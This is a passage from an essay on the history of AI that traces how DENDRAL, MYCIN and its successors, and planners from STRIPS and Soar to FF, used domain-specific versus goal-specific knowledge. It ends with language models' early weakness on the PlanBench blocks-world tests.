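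The builders moved back towards general knowledge in one part of the program. In the early 1970s, the Predictor used separate rules for each class of compound. A later version replaced them with a "half-order theory", which allowed almost any bond to break, with a few restrictions. For example, double bonds could not break, and no more than two hydrogen atoms could move between fragments. This theory was worse at telling similar molecules apart, but the builders no longer had to supply rules for every class.

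Parts of DENDRAL also served other goals. Chemists used CONGEN, a later program built around an improved structure generator, to list possible precursors of compounds found in sea creatures and possible products of chemical reactions. The project also used DENDRAL to check about a dozen published papers for structures the chemists might have missed. The program often found alternatives that fitted the published evidence, although further experiments confirmed the published answer in all but one case. The method of listing structures, first used to find a compound's structure, also worked for finding gaps in someone else's argument.

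Meta-DENDRAL involved a larger change of goal. DENDRAL used a theory of fragmentation to identify unknown molecules, whereas Meta-DENDRAL was meant to work out that theory from known molecules and their spectra. Buchanan, Feigenbaum and Lederberg described the plan in *A Heuristic Programming Study of Theory Formation in Science* (1971), when they had written only part of the program. They kept DENDRAL's way of representing molecules and many of its routines.

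The builders also had to add a good deal, because DENDRAL searched through possible molecules, while Meta-DENDRAL searched through the ways a known molecule might break up and rearrange. Meta-DENDRAL needed a new generator, new ways to limit the search, and a way to choose between explanations, which was to prefer the one with the fewest steps. The builders also revised the Predictor extensively so that a program could analyse and change its theory. Lindsay and colleagues later called the move from DENDRAL to Meta-DENDRAL "a surprisingly small step", because the basic method needed no reorganisation.

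That is a judgement by the people who built both programs, and the same retrospective also contains evidence against it. Lindsay and colleagues write that almost all of DENDRAL's knowledge was "tailored to the task of molecular structure elucidation", meaning finding out how molecules are put together. The structure generator could in principle have worked on any problem whose solutions are networks of connected points, such as circuit design, but they had not heard of anyone using it outside chemistry.

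On balance, DENDRAL supports the view that high competence needs specialised knowledge, but only weakly supports the view that this knowledge serves a single goal. The most reusable parts were the representation of molecules, the generator and the theory of fragmentation. The Planner's rules were harder to reuse, but the program could derive many of them from the theory.

### The lesson that researchers drew

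DENDRAL's builders saw its success partly as an example of a trade-off between generality and power. Newell had written in 1969 that the more general a method is, the less powerful it tends to be. Every extra condition in a problem gives a method more information to use. If a molecule is known to be an amine, for instance, the method can rule out every structure without nitrogen.

That condition limits the domain but not the goal, since it is as helpful for predicting an amine's spectrum as for identifying the amine. The trade-off also applies more clearly to individual methods than to whole systems. When DENDRAL's builders added a method specialised for amines, the program became much better at amines and could still attempt everything else, because it kept its general methods.

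Feigenbaum had made a similar observation in 1968, but he linked power to "task-specific information". The project's members later described this in terms of the knowledge principle, the idea that high performance comes mainly from specific knowledge about a domain. In an archive note, Feigenbaum called the 1971 paper the first publication of the idea that "knowledge is power". Lindsay and colleagues considered DENDRAL a major part of the evidence for the principle, and added that even a simple inference method is enough if the knowledge is good.

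DENDRAL is good evidence that knowledge matters, but its search was not simple. Listing every ring-free structure exactly once required a carefully designed algorithm, and extending this to molecules with rings required new mathematics. Lindsay and colleagues also pointed out that earlier systems had used specialised knowledge. People had put it into GPS when they defined its states and operators, but researchers had underestimated how much of it a real problem requires.

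In *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge* (1977), Goldstein and Papert announced a "shift in paradigm" in the field, from a strategy based on power to one based on knowledge. They argued that a decade of experience had shown uniform search to be hopelessly inefficient on complex problems, and that the main task was now to represent large amounts of knowledge so that a program could use it effectively.

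Their idea of knowledge was broad enough to include general ways of solving problems and even how to learn, such as how to find and correct one's own mistakes. They stressed that a program needs knowledge in a usable form, which fits the DENDRAL team's experience with the Predictor.

In *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, Newell (1983) doubted that there had been a paradigm shift. He argued that search always reappeared in programs with a lot of knowledge, unless their problems were very easy compared with the knowledge people had given them. He also pointed out that chess programs had become highly successful by the mid-1970s while examining about a million positions per move.

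Newell distinguished two kinds of search. The first explores possible solutions, whose number can grow explosively. The second looks through the system's memory for knowledge to guide the first, and it can be much faster because the system's designers can organise the memory in advance. Newell thought that an intelligent system needs both, and that the debate had broadened the field rather than replaced one approach with another.

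DENDRAL fits this account well. Its Planner matched stored rules against a spectrum, and its Structure Generator then searched the remaining possibilities. When the rules and the NMR data left only one structure, there was almost nothing to search, the kind of exception Newell allowed for. Newell admitted to being a partisan in this history, but DENDRAL's builders were partisans too, and their own description of the program supports his point.

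### Whether human expertise transfers

Feigenbaum and colleagues also defended specialised programs by pointing to human experts, observing that a chess master is unlikely to be an expert in algebra or mass spectrometry as well. If even people cannot carry their expertise from one field to another, it seems unreasonable to expect a program to.

The best-known evidence comes from chess. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position for a few seconds and asked them to reproduce it. A master remembered far more of a position from a real game than weaker players did, but had no such advantage when the pieces were placed at random. The master's advantage came from familiarity with the patterns that occur in chess, not from a better general memory. Researchers have estimated that an expert recognises between 10,000 and 100,000 of these patterns.

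Later research on training supports the same conclusion. In 2017, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed meta-analyses of training in chess, music and working memory. They found that the training had little or no benefit for unrelated abilities in studies with good control groups.

These findings concern transfer between domains. A chess master who takes up algebra has to learn a new subject, so a poor start is weak evidence about whether knowledge of chess is tied to the goal of winning. A more direct test would be to have the master teach a beginner, compose a chess puzzle or spot a cheat.

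People do carry over skills between tasks that rely on some of the same knowledge, as shown by many experiments that VanLehn (1988) reviewed in *Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Acquisition*. In one of them, people practised for six hours on a text editor and then switched to a version that assigned different keys to the same commands. They started well ahead of beginners and went on improving at the normal rate. But according to the review, complete transfer between domains never occurs, and it is doubtful whether training in one field improves thinking in general.

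VanLehn's review also reports that people who have just solved one puzzle often fail to use the solution on a second puzzle with the same underlying structure, but do better once somebody tells them that the two are related. They had the relevant knowledge but did not recognise that it applied. Poor transfer to a new task can therefore make expertise look more specialised than it is.

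## MYCIN's knowledge put to a second use

Edward Shortliffe, Bruce Buchanan and others at Stanford built the medical program MYCIN in the 1970s to advise physicians on treating bacterial infections. The group later applied MYCIN's reasoning machinery to other subjects, and William Clancey used its medical rules to teach students. His work was an early trial of expert knowledge on a new task in the same subject.

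### One rule and how MYCIN used it

MYCIN's medical knowledge consisted mainly of about 450 if-then rules. One of them, the "alcoholic rule", concerns meningitis, an inflammation of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, gives it in roughly this form:

If

1. the infection is meningitis,
2. only circumstantial evidence is available,
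3. the meningitis is bacterial,
4. the patient is over 17, and
5. the patient is an alcoholic,

then the cause may be *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2).

Evidence is circumstantial when no one in the laboratory has yet seen the organism. The numbers are certainty factors, on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). When two rules supported the same conclusion with factors x and y, MYCIN combined them as x + y(1 − x). Another rule gives *E. coli* a factor of 0.4 if the patient is taking steroids, so the combined factor for an alcoholic on steroids would be 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52.

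MYCIN worked backwards from its goals, a method called backward chaining. To find out which organisms might be causing an infection, it tried every rule that drew a conclusion about that question, in numerical order. The alcoholic rule's first condition concerns the type of infection, so MYCIN made finding the type a subgoal and tried all the rules relevant to it. When it needed a fact that no rule could supply, such as whether the patient drank heavily, it asked the physician.

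MYCIN's inference engine contained almost no medical knowledge. Like GPS, MYCIN kept its general machinery separate from its knowledge of the subject, so researchers could change either one and keep the other.

### A blinded comparison with physicians

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested the program on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose the cases from a county hospital's records. Five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a hospital resident and a medical student each prescribed drugs based on the same written summaries that the researchers used to run MYCIN. The researchers added MYCIN's prescription and the treatment the patient had received, making ten prescriptions for each case.

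Eight specialists from other institutions then judged every prescription, without knowing that one of the prescribers was a program. These are some of the results:

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (out of 80) | Cases in which most judges approved (out of 10) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
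| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Average of the five specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but it led the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80. The differences among the ten prescribers as a group were statistically significant, perhaps largely because of the low scores at the bottom. With only ten cases, it is safest to conclude that MYCIN did about as well as the specialists. The judges also disagreed a good deal. In one case, four prescribed only penicillin, as MYCIN had, while the other four wanted to add a second drug and rejected MYCIN's choice.

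The physicians who had treated the patients also covered every organism, but they used more drugs than MYCIN did. In eight cases they gave two or three drugs, and in six of those eight, one or none would have been enough. MYCIN was clearly competent at the specific job of choosing drugs for meningitis before the laboratory has identified the cause.

### New subjects for the same engine

The first reuse experiment began in 1974, when Bill van Melle replaced MYCIN's medical rules with fifteen rules for finding faults in a car horn, taken from a Pontiac service manual. *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine* reports that this small system supported the team's belief that the engine was general. The experiment also revealed a few places where the code was still specific to medicine, since the programmers had sometimes used "organism" to mean "cause".

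The team developed the engine into EMYCIN, short for "essential MYCIN", a tool for building other advice programs. In *A Domain-Independent Production-Rule System for Consultation Programs*, Van Melle (1979) reported that people had already used it in several areas of medicine and in engineering. PUFF, one of the medical programs, interpreted lung function tests with about 60 rules. On 144 cases, PUFF's diagnoses agreed with one physician's to within one degree of severity 94% of the time, compared with 91% for a second physician.

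SACON was a harder test of generality because it had nothing to do with medicine. It advised engineers on how to set up MARC, a large program that simulates how structures such as aircraft wings behave under stress. Learning to use all of MARC's options well took about a year. Bennett and Engelmore (1981), in *Experience Using EMYCIN*, estimate that SACON's 170 rules took two months of an expert's time and about two more months for programming and testing. The engine's medical origins showed in only a few places, mainly the wording of its questions and advice.

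By the time the team built CLOT, a program for diagnosing bleeding disorders, EMYCIN had better tools for entering rules. CLOT's first 60 or so rules took about 60 person-hours, but they came from a third-year medical student and no expert had yet refined them. Bennett and Engelmore expected the detailed work needed for expert performance to go faster once these first rules were in place, but they had not been able to test this.

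These figures are much lower than the four years that went into MYCIN's rules, although those years also included working out how to build such a program. The engine saved work, but somebody still had to get knowledge of the new subject from an expert and write it down, much as somebody had to write a task environment for GPS.

EMYCIN was also less general than its range of subjects suggests. SACON chose among 36 types of analysis, and CLOT among 13 diagnoses. For both, the builders could list the possible answers in advance, and the program gathered evidence to pick from the list. A program that has to construct its answer, such as a timetable or one of DENDRAL's millions of possible molecules, needs a different method. EMYCIN's questioning was also restrictive, because the program's goals determined the order of the questions and it had no way to follow up an unexpected answer.

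So EMYCIN moved easily from infections to aircraft wings because the two subjects, though very different, posed similar kinds of problems.

### The same rules for teaching

The second experiment kept MYCIN's medical rules but changed the goal to teaching. Shortliffe had suggested in 1974 that MYCIN could present a patient to a student, compare the student's questions and conclusions with its own, and teach whatever was missing. According to *Intelligent Computer-Aided Instruction*, which draws partly on a 1982 report by Clancey and Buchanan, the team thought at first that the rules and tables already contained enough medical knowledge and expected to add only knowledge about how to teach.

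This confidence had some basis, because the rules already had a modest second use. When MYCIN asked a question, a physician could type "WHY", and the program would translate the rule it was trying to apply into English. The judges later approved of MYCIN's prescriptions, which also suggested that the medical knowledge in the rules was sound.

Clancey's teaching program, GUIDON, was running by early 1979. *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring* (Clancey, 1979) describes how it worked. MYCIN first solved a case and recorded every rule it tried. The student then played the physician, asking for facts about the patient and suggesting causes. GUIDON compared the student's suggestions with MYCIN's record to estimate which rules the student had used. About 200 teaching rules determined whether it gave a hint, asked a question or explained something.

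GUIDON's teaching rules were easy to reuse. In *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, Clancey (1986) reports that it took about an hour to make GUIDON teach from SACON's engineering rules instead of MYCIN's medical ones. The tutoring knowledge was specific to the goal of teaching but almost independent of the domain.

Teaching from the medical rules was harder. In one trial dialogue, a student suggested the bacterium *Neisseria meningitidis* and gave the patient's age, 34, as the reason. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for this. But MYCIN had a rule connecting *Neisseria* with ages 15 to 55, and the student's idea was reasonable.

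But the rule had other conditions, which MYCIN had not yet established, and GUIDON could not identify age as the important one. It also could not assume that age always mattered, because the alcoholic rule includes an age condition only to stop the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic, not as evidence for anything.

### What the rules left out

Clancey went through MYCIN's rules to find out what a teacher would need that they did not contain. The alcoholic rule lacks three things.

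MYCIN's rule about alcoholic patients gives no reason for its conclusion. Alcoholics may breathe in fluid from their mouths and throats, which carries organisms into the lungs, and their defences against infection are weaker. A student who learns this is more likely to remember the rule and know when it applies. Clancey's clearest example of a missing reason is a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug builds up in growing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth. Someone who knows this can see that a doctor should break the rule if the infection might kill the child and tetracycline would cure it.

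The rule also contains very little about how its concepts are related. MYCIN did not record anywhere that *E. coli* is a bacterium, or that alcoholism and steroid treatment both belong to a group of conditions that weaken the body's defences. Physicians use such groupings to decide what to ask. A doctor might first ask whether anything has weakened the patient's defences, and ask for details only if the answer is yes.

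Finally, a strategy is implicit in the order of the conditions. The program has to establish that there is an infection, then that it is meningitis, then that it is bacterial, before it considers particular organisms. The rule's author chose this order so that MYCIN would proceed from general to specific. But the rule language treated all five conditions alike, so nothing marked some as steps in a plan and another as medical evidence.

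Below that level, MYCIN had no strategy to teach. When it compared particular organisms, it tried the rules in the order people had typed them in. In one consultation it asked about brain surgery, then crowded housing, then alcoholism, then whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The questions seem to jump about because they related to different hypotheses. The order hardly affected the advice, since MYCIN eventually tried every relevant rule, but it would be a poor model for a student.

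Many of DENDRAL's rules were compiled knowledge, but MYCIN had no underlying theory of disease from which its builders could derive new rules. When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify the rules they followed, the physicians often could not, or answered slowly and tentatively. The experts may never have held some of the missing knowledge in a form they could write down.

Clancey based these conclusions on trial dialogues and a close reading of the rules, not on measurements of how much students learned. They are still convincing, because anyone can check whether a rule contains a reason. But they concern a demanding kind of teaching, and a program that only quizzed students on MYCIN's conclusions could have used the rules largely as they were.

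### Taking the strategy out of the rules

Clancey and Reed Letsinger rebuilt the program as NEOMYCIN, which stored these kinds of knowledge separately. Clancey and Letsinger (1981), in *NEOMYCIN*, show what happened to a version of the alcoholic rule:

| Part of the old rule | Its job | Where it went in NEOMYCIN |
|---|---|---|
| The infection is meningitis, and it is bacterial | To narrow the search step by step | A classification of diseases, and a separate strategy for searching it |
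| Only circumstantial evidence is available | To settle how much weight the evidence deserves | General rules for weighing evidence |
| The patient is over 17 | To avoid a pointless question | A separate screening rule |
| Alcoholism suggests *Diplococcus* | To link a fact about the patient to a cause | A simple medical rule |

The second row had been especially wasteful, because the builders had written one principle into 40 separate pairs of rules. Under that principle, MYCIN gave circumstantial evidence less weight when the laboratory had also seen an organism.

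NEOMYCIN's strategy consisted of rules that mentioned no diseases. One rule applied when two possible diagnoses differed in some feature of the disease process, such as its location or duration, and had the program ask a question that would distinguish between them. This rule isn't specific to meningitis and would work equally well for faults in an engine.

Reorganising the old rules was not enough. MYCIN advised physicians who already suspected meningitis and had ordered the right tests, so its rules did not cover when to suspect the disease. They covered only two kinds of infection and no other illnesses with similar symptoms. Clancey and Letsinger had to add competing explanations, such as poisoning and tumours, and facts about how diseases develop. They also added rules that suggested a diagnosis early, such as considering meningitis when a patient has a stiff neck and a headache.

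These additions required a different strategy. Working down from the most general category is practical with two infections, but not with all the causes of headache and fever. NEOMYCIN therefore started with whatever diagnosis the first symptoms suggested, moved up to identify which broad kinds of illness were possible, and then worked down again.

Clancey's group later removed NEOMYCIN's medical knowledge to make a general tool called HERACLES, just as EMYCIN had been made from MYCIN, but this time the diagnostic strategy was kept. They used HERACLES to build CASTER, which diagnosed faults in metal castings. The strategy had been implicit in the order of the conditions in MYCIN's medical rules. Now it could work in another domain, as long as the goal was still diagnosis.

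Clancey reports that the separation took many hours of discussion with the people who wrote the rules, just to find out what each condition was for. The sample case that Clancey and Letsinger published used a simple version of NEOMYCIN, with only one or two rules for most hypotheses. The case demonstrates a more natural way of reasoning, but it doesn't show that the rebuilt program could match MYCIN's results with the outside specialists.

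### The interaction problem

Tom Bylander and B. Chandrasekaran, at Ohio State University, thought difficulties like these were to be expected. In a 1987 paper on "generic tasks," they wrote that how people represent knowledge depends strongly on the problem they want to solve and the inference method they plan to use. They called this the "interaction problem."

MYCIN illustrates both halves of this claim. The problem it was built to solve influenced what its builders wrote down. A teacher needs the reason behind the tetracycline rule, but an adviser doesn't, because the steps from the drug to the blackened teeth are the same for every patient.

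The influence of the inference method is less obvious. MYCIN treated "organisms that might be causing the infection" as one question with many possible answers, so backward chaining applied the rules for all the organisms together. Clancey pointed out that if the builders had made each organism a separate yes-or-no question, the same engine would have examined them one at a time, as a physician might. Writing the same medical facts this way would have made little difference to the advice, but the program would have seemed to have a train of thought.

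Chandrasekaran's group responded by building a separate tool for each generic task. A generic task combines a common type of problem, such as classifying something within a hierarchy, with a method for solving it and the form of knowledge the method needs. The group accepted the interaction and tried to make use of it. A builder who knew the problem was classification would know what to ask the expert, and the resulting knowledge would fit the method.

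This approach makes a method easy to move to a new domain, but the facts collected for it may need rewriting before they can be used for a different task.

### The reply from KADS

Other researchers thought the interaction was real but limited. The best-known version of their approach came from KADS, a European project on methods for building knowledge-based systems. Bob Wielinga, Guus Schreiber and Joost Breuker of the University of Amsterdam presented it in 1992 and proposed describing a system's expertise in separate layers. The domain layer contains the subject's facts and concepts. The inference layer contains basic reasoning steps, such as proposing a hypothesis or comparing it with the evidence. Further layers control when and why to take each step.

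The layers connect through roles. A step in diagnosis refers to a "finding" and a "hypothesis" rather than to alcoholism or *Diplococcus*, and a separate mapping shows which concepts in the domain can fill each role. For another task, the builders can keep the concepts and write a new mapping. Clancey's separation of medical facts from strategy was an important influence on this work.

Later projects made the domain layer more explicit by writing it as an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain and how they are related. They also built libraries of problem-solving methods. One method, propose-and-revise, builds a design piece by piece and applies a stored fix whenever the design breaks a constraint. In 1995, John Gennari, Russ Altman and Mark Musen described how they had taken this method from lift design and used it to work out the arrangement of parts of a ribosome,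 the cell structure that makes proteins.

It is impressive that the method transferred so far, but like the move from MYCIN to SACON, this combines an old method with new knowledge. It does not show that one body of knowledge can serve several goals. A mapping can relabel existing knowledge, so that "alcoholism" counts as a finding in diagnosis and as a topic in a lesson, but it cannot supply an explanation of how alcoholism leads to infection if nobody has recorded one.

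Knowledge can be reused despite the interaction problem, and NEOMYCIN is good evidence of this. Clancey and Letsinger separated the medical association in the alcoholic rule from the conditions around it, and the association was still usable. Bylander and Chandrasekaran were right about what happens when people write knowledge with a single use in mind, but KADS showed that builders can avoid much of the damage by planning for other uses from the start. This takes extra work, which the first use alone may not justify.

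Clancey also considered rewriting MYCIN's rules to follow each infection step by step, from the organism's entry into the body to the symptoms. This would have suited teaching but made diagnosis harder, since nobody can directly observe most of those steps in a patient. Physicians often work out how the organism got in only after they have a diagnosis, to check that everything fits. Clancey therefore doubted that one set of rules could both lead quickly to a diagnosis and model the disease. He thought a system should store the underlying explanations as well as the quick rules, even though they partly overlap.

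### What was tied to the goal

In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey (1982) called MYCIN's rules "unsuitable for use in other settings", such as teaching. That description fits the rules as written, but it is too strong for the medical knowledge in them. In the 1983 version, Clancey concluded that the basic links between evidence and causes were a valid account of what experts know. Those links hold whether the system is teaching a student or advising a physician.

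The encoding was tied much more closely to the goal. MYCIN's builders put strategy, screening and evidence into one list of conditions, which suited a program that only had to give advice and made the rules quick to write and test. But somebody had to take the rules apart before they could be put to a new use. Most of what the builders had hidden could be recovered, but only because they were still available to explain it.

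The goal also shaped which knowledge MYCIN's builders included, a problem that better encoding would not have solved. A good teacher needs to know the reasons for MYCIN's rules and the illnesses that resemble meningitis, but MYCIN could do without them. Still, this knowledge is about the same domain, and once added, it can be used for more than teaching. Clancey mentions an outbreak of meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area caused by *Coccidioides*, a fungus that people normally caught by visiting the San Joaquin Valley. These patients had not been there, but unusual winds had carried the organism to them. A physician who understood how the infection spread could make sense of the cases, but MYCIN's rules could not account for them, even though it was designed to diagnose infections.

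## Planners that accept any goal, from STRIPS to language models

While some researchers built expert systems such as DENDRAL and MYCIN, others kept working on programs that could take any goal, a field now called automated planning. A planner receives a starting situation, a goal and a description of what each available action does, and looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. *Problem Solving* (Knoblock, 1993) traces this work from GPS through STRIPS to the planners of the 1980s and 1990s.

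### STRIPS and the blocks world

Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built STRIPS at the Stanford Research Institute. Fikes had arrived there from Carnegie Mellon in 1969, "steeped in a GPS-based heuristic problem solving tradition", as the two later wrote. STRIPS used means-ends analysis to guide its search, as GPS had (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971).

The most lasting part of STRIPS was its way of describing actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before anyone can perform it. It also has an add list of facts it makes true and a delete list of facts it makes false, and all other facts stay the same.

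The usual example is the blocks world, in which a single hand rearranges blocks on a table. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) gives the four actions and their main restrictions. The hand can hold only one block, and it can take only a clear block, meaning one with nothing on top.

| Action | Preconditions | Add list | Delete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is on the table and clear; hand is empty | hand holds X | X is on the table; X is clear; hand is empty |
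| Put down X | hand holds X | X is on the table and clear; hand is empty | hand holds X |
| Stack X on Y | hand holds X; Y is clear | X is on Y; X is clear; hand is empty | hand holds X; Y is clear |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y and clear; hand is empty | hand holds X; Y is clear | X is on Y; X is clear; hand is empty |

Suppose block C is on block A, while A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The shortest plan takes six actions: unstack C from A, put C down, pick up B, stack it on C, pick up A, and stack it on B.

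Nothing in the table refers to this tower, so a user who wants a different one only has to change the list of goal facts. GPS also took its goal separately, but it needed a hand-written table of connections for each domain. In STRIPS, the add lists already show which actions can produce a missing fact, so the planner can work out the connections itself. Since 1998, most planners have shared a notation called the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Somebody still has to describe the domain, usually in one file, with the starting situation and goal in another.

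### Complete knowledge is not enough

The four descriptions fully specify how this blocks world works, but even with such complete knowledge, a planner may take far too long to find a plan. Bylander (1994) showed in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a plan exists is in general PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory, however long it takes, and PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in that class. Nobody knows an efficient method for solving them, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

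The proof turns a computer program into a planning problem. Facts record what is in each memory cell, and each action carries out one step of the program. The goal is for the program to answer yes, so a plan exists only if it does. A planner that was always fast could therefore predict the outcome of any program with limited memory, including programs that run for an enormous number of steps.

Bylander found that the result holds even if every action has only two preconditions and two effects (*Complexity Results for Planning*, 1991). But it describes the worst case. Hoffmann and Nebel point out that in almost all the domains researchers use for testing, a planner could in principle find some plan in polynomial time, though perhaps not the shortest (*The FF Planning System*, 2011). For example, in the blocks world it can put every block on the table and then build the towers from the bottom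 up. This method works for every possible tower, so it is knowledge about the domain rather than knowledge about a particular goal. A general planner needs a way to get such knowledge or to plan without it.

### Soar and learning from solved subgoals

One approach was to let the program learn from its own searches. *SOAR* (Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom, 1987) described a general problem solver that treated every task as a search through possible states. When Soar's rules did not determine the next step, it set up a subgoal to choose one, for example by trying each option and comparing the results. It then stored the answer as a new rule, a process called chunking. The rule's conditions were the facts that the answer had depended on, so Soar could skip the search whenever those facts came up again.

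Laird and colleagues tested this on the work of R1, an expert system with about 3,300 rules that Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure its computers. Their version, R1-Soar, at first covered about 16% of what R1 did. They gave it the possible operations and the requirements for a valid configuration, but no advice about which operation to choose. They then added a few rules of advice by hand and counted the decisions Soar needed for one small order:

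| Rules of advice added by hand | Decisions without learning | Decisions while learning | Decisions when repeating the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,731 | 485 | 7 |
| 2 | 243 | 111 | 7 |
| 10 | 150 | 90 | 7 |

The version without advice already had 232 rules, and adding two more cut the work by 86%. High competence on this order required a lot of knowledge of the domain but very little advice about what to choose. Soar could also learn the advice itself, but it needed 59 new rules because the rules it learned were narrower than the hand-written ones.

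The sevens in the last column come from repeating exactly the same order, so they are less impressive than they look. Laird and colleagues also ran a larger version of R1-Soar on 15 typical orders. Learning saved an average of 14% the first time through, mostly because Soar reused rules within the order where it had learned them. Rules carried over from one order to another had only a small effect, and some made things worse because they were too general and misdirected the search.

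A smaller experiment changed the goal itself. In the eight puzzle, a player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three board to reach a target arrangement. Soar examined 20 states to solve one such puzzle without learning. It examined 16 after practising on a puzzle with a different start and target, and 10 after practising on the original puzzle. Practice with a different goal therefore saved 4 states, or 40% of the 10 saved by practice with the same goal.

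The transfer depended on how Soar represented the board. Laird and colleagues tried a version that recorded each tile's position relative to where it belonged, rather than its absolute position. With this version, Soar needed 61 rules instead of 112 for a complete set of solutions. The rules also worked for other target arrangements, because they referred to the place where a tile belonged. A rule about the top left corner would fit only some targets. Whether knowledge learned from the same experience is tied to one goal can therefore depend on how the problem is represented.

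Learning more rules can also make a planner slower, because checking at each step whether the rules apply can take longer than the search they would save. Steven Minton found this in the late 1980s with PRODIGY, a planner developed at Carnegie Mellon. He estimated a rule's value by multiplying the average time it saved by how often it applied, then subtracting the average time spent checking it. PRODIGY then discarded rules with a negative value. By this measure, a rule that helps with only one goal is rarely worth keeping if the goals keep changing.

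### Hand-written advice in the 2002 competition

People can also write the advice themselves. A typical rule for the blocks world is never to disturb a tower that already matches the goal. The rule works for any tower because it refers to the current goal, whatever it is, but it doesn't help with routing trucks.

The international planning competition of 2002 included three planners with hand-written advice for each domain, alongside fully automatic ones that received only the domain description. Long and Fox (2011), in *The 3rd International Planning Competition*, report how many problems each planner solved. These are the three planners with advice and three of the leading automatic ones:

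| Planner | Hand-written advice | Attempted | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLPlan | yes | 894 | 894 |
| SHOP2 | yes | 904 | 899 |
| TALPlanner | yes | 610 | 610 |
| LPG | no | 428 | 372 (87%) |
| FF | no | 284 | 237 (83%) |
| MIPS | no | 508 | 331 (65%) |

The planners with advice solved almost every problem, including many larger ones that the organisers had not intended for the automatic planners. FF tried 76 of these larger problems anyway and solved 70. TLPlan was consistently faster than FF in the parts of the competition that both entered. But advice did not consistently lead to better plans. For example, when actions had fixed durations, LPG's plans were consistently better than TLPlan's.

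The organisers had hoped to measure how much work went into the advice but found no useful way to do it. The teams had about two months to study the domains, write their rules and test them. One competitor said that with less time the results would have been significantly worse. The table therefore compares automatic planners with planners that had an unknown amount of human help. The same kind of hidden work went into GPS's task environments.

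In one set of problems, the stated goal was to have satellites end up pointing at particular targets, which was easy, but the organisers scored each plan by how much data the satellites collected. FF found short plans that met the stated goals but collected no data. MIPS collected a little after some careful adjustments. The plans from TLPlan and SHOP2 collected far more, and Long and Fox credit the knowledge that people had put into those planners. FF could accept any list of facts to make true, but "collect as much data as possible" is not a goal of that kind.

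### Guidance computed from the domain description

FF, short for Fast-Forward, had outperformed all the other fully automatic planners at the previous competition, in 2000, without advice for any domain. It guides its search by solving an easier version of the problem in which actions have no delete lists, so a fact that becomes true stays true. Hoffmann and Nebel proved that a planner can solve such a relaxed problem in polynomial time. FF uses the number of actions in the relaxed solution as a heuristic, an estimate of the distance to the goal.

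For the tower with A on B and B on C, the relaxed solution has five actions:

1. Unstack C from A, which makes A clear. The hand now holds C but still counts as empty.
2. Pick up B.
3. Pick up A. The hand now holds all three blocks.
4. Stack B on C, which still counts as clear.
5. Stack A on B, which also still counts as clear.

The estimate is 5, and the real answer is 6. The relaxed solution leaves out putting C down because the hand always counts as empty.

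Suppose the goal is only to have B on A. The relaxed solution is to unstack C, pick up B and stack it on A, so the estimate is 3. The real plan again needs one more action, to put C down. The old estimate of 5 is useless for the new goal, but the planner can compute a new one from the same four descriptions without any help. In the town example, this is like using the street map to make a rough table of directions to the hospital when someone asks for it.

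The estimate can be misleading. If the hand starts on the original tower by picking up B, the estimate falls from 5 to 4, but the true distance rises from 6 to 7, because C is still on A and the hand will have to put B down again. The correct first move, unstacking C, leaves the estimate at 5. A planner therefore still has to search, using the estimates to decide what to try first.

FF does not always find the shortest relaxed solution either. According to *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011), finding the shortest is a hard problem, so FF accepts a solution that may be longer than necessary. But if the relaxed problem has no solution from some state, the real problem has none either, as *The Metric-FF Planning System* (2011) explains, so the planner can safely abandon that state.

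LAMA, a planner from around 2010 that researchers still use for comparison, combines FF's estimate with landmarks, which are facts that have to be true at some point in every plan. In the original example, "A is clear" is a landmark because A has to become clear before the hand can pick it up. LAMA finds landmarks from the action descriptions and the goal, and gives priority to states with fewer landmarks left to reach.

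Recent evidence suggests that estimates of this kind are surprisingly good. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) tested an older estimate that also ignores delete lists. They ranked problems by this estimate and by the length of the shortest plan, and the average correlation between the two rankings over three domains was 0.93 (1 would mean the same order). A neural network they designed for the purpose and trained on other domains reached only 0.40. They used only problems with plans of up to 12 actions, so the estimate may do worse on problems that need longer plans.

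FF draws on some human knowledge. Hoffmann and Nebel developed it by watching how it performed on familiar test domains, and they acknowledge that this biased the design towards those domains. But none of that knowledge concerned a particular goal. FF's competence does depend on goal-specific guidance, but replacing that guidance for a new goal takes almost no effort.

### Language models as planners

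Language models were not designed as planners, and for several years they were poor at planning. The best-known test is PlanBench, which Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues introduced in 2022. Its blocks world problems have three to five blocks, and *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) describes a set of 600 of them. PlanBench also has a "Mystery" version, which contains the same problems with different words. Picking up a block becomes "attack", for instance, and unstacking one becomes "feast". The change doesn't affect a conventional planner, which never uses the meaning of the words, but some early language models solved none of the renamed problems.

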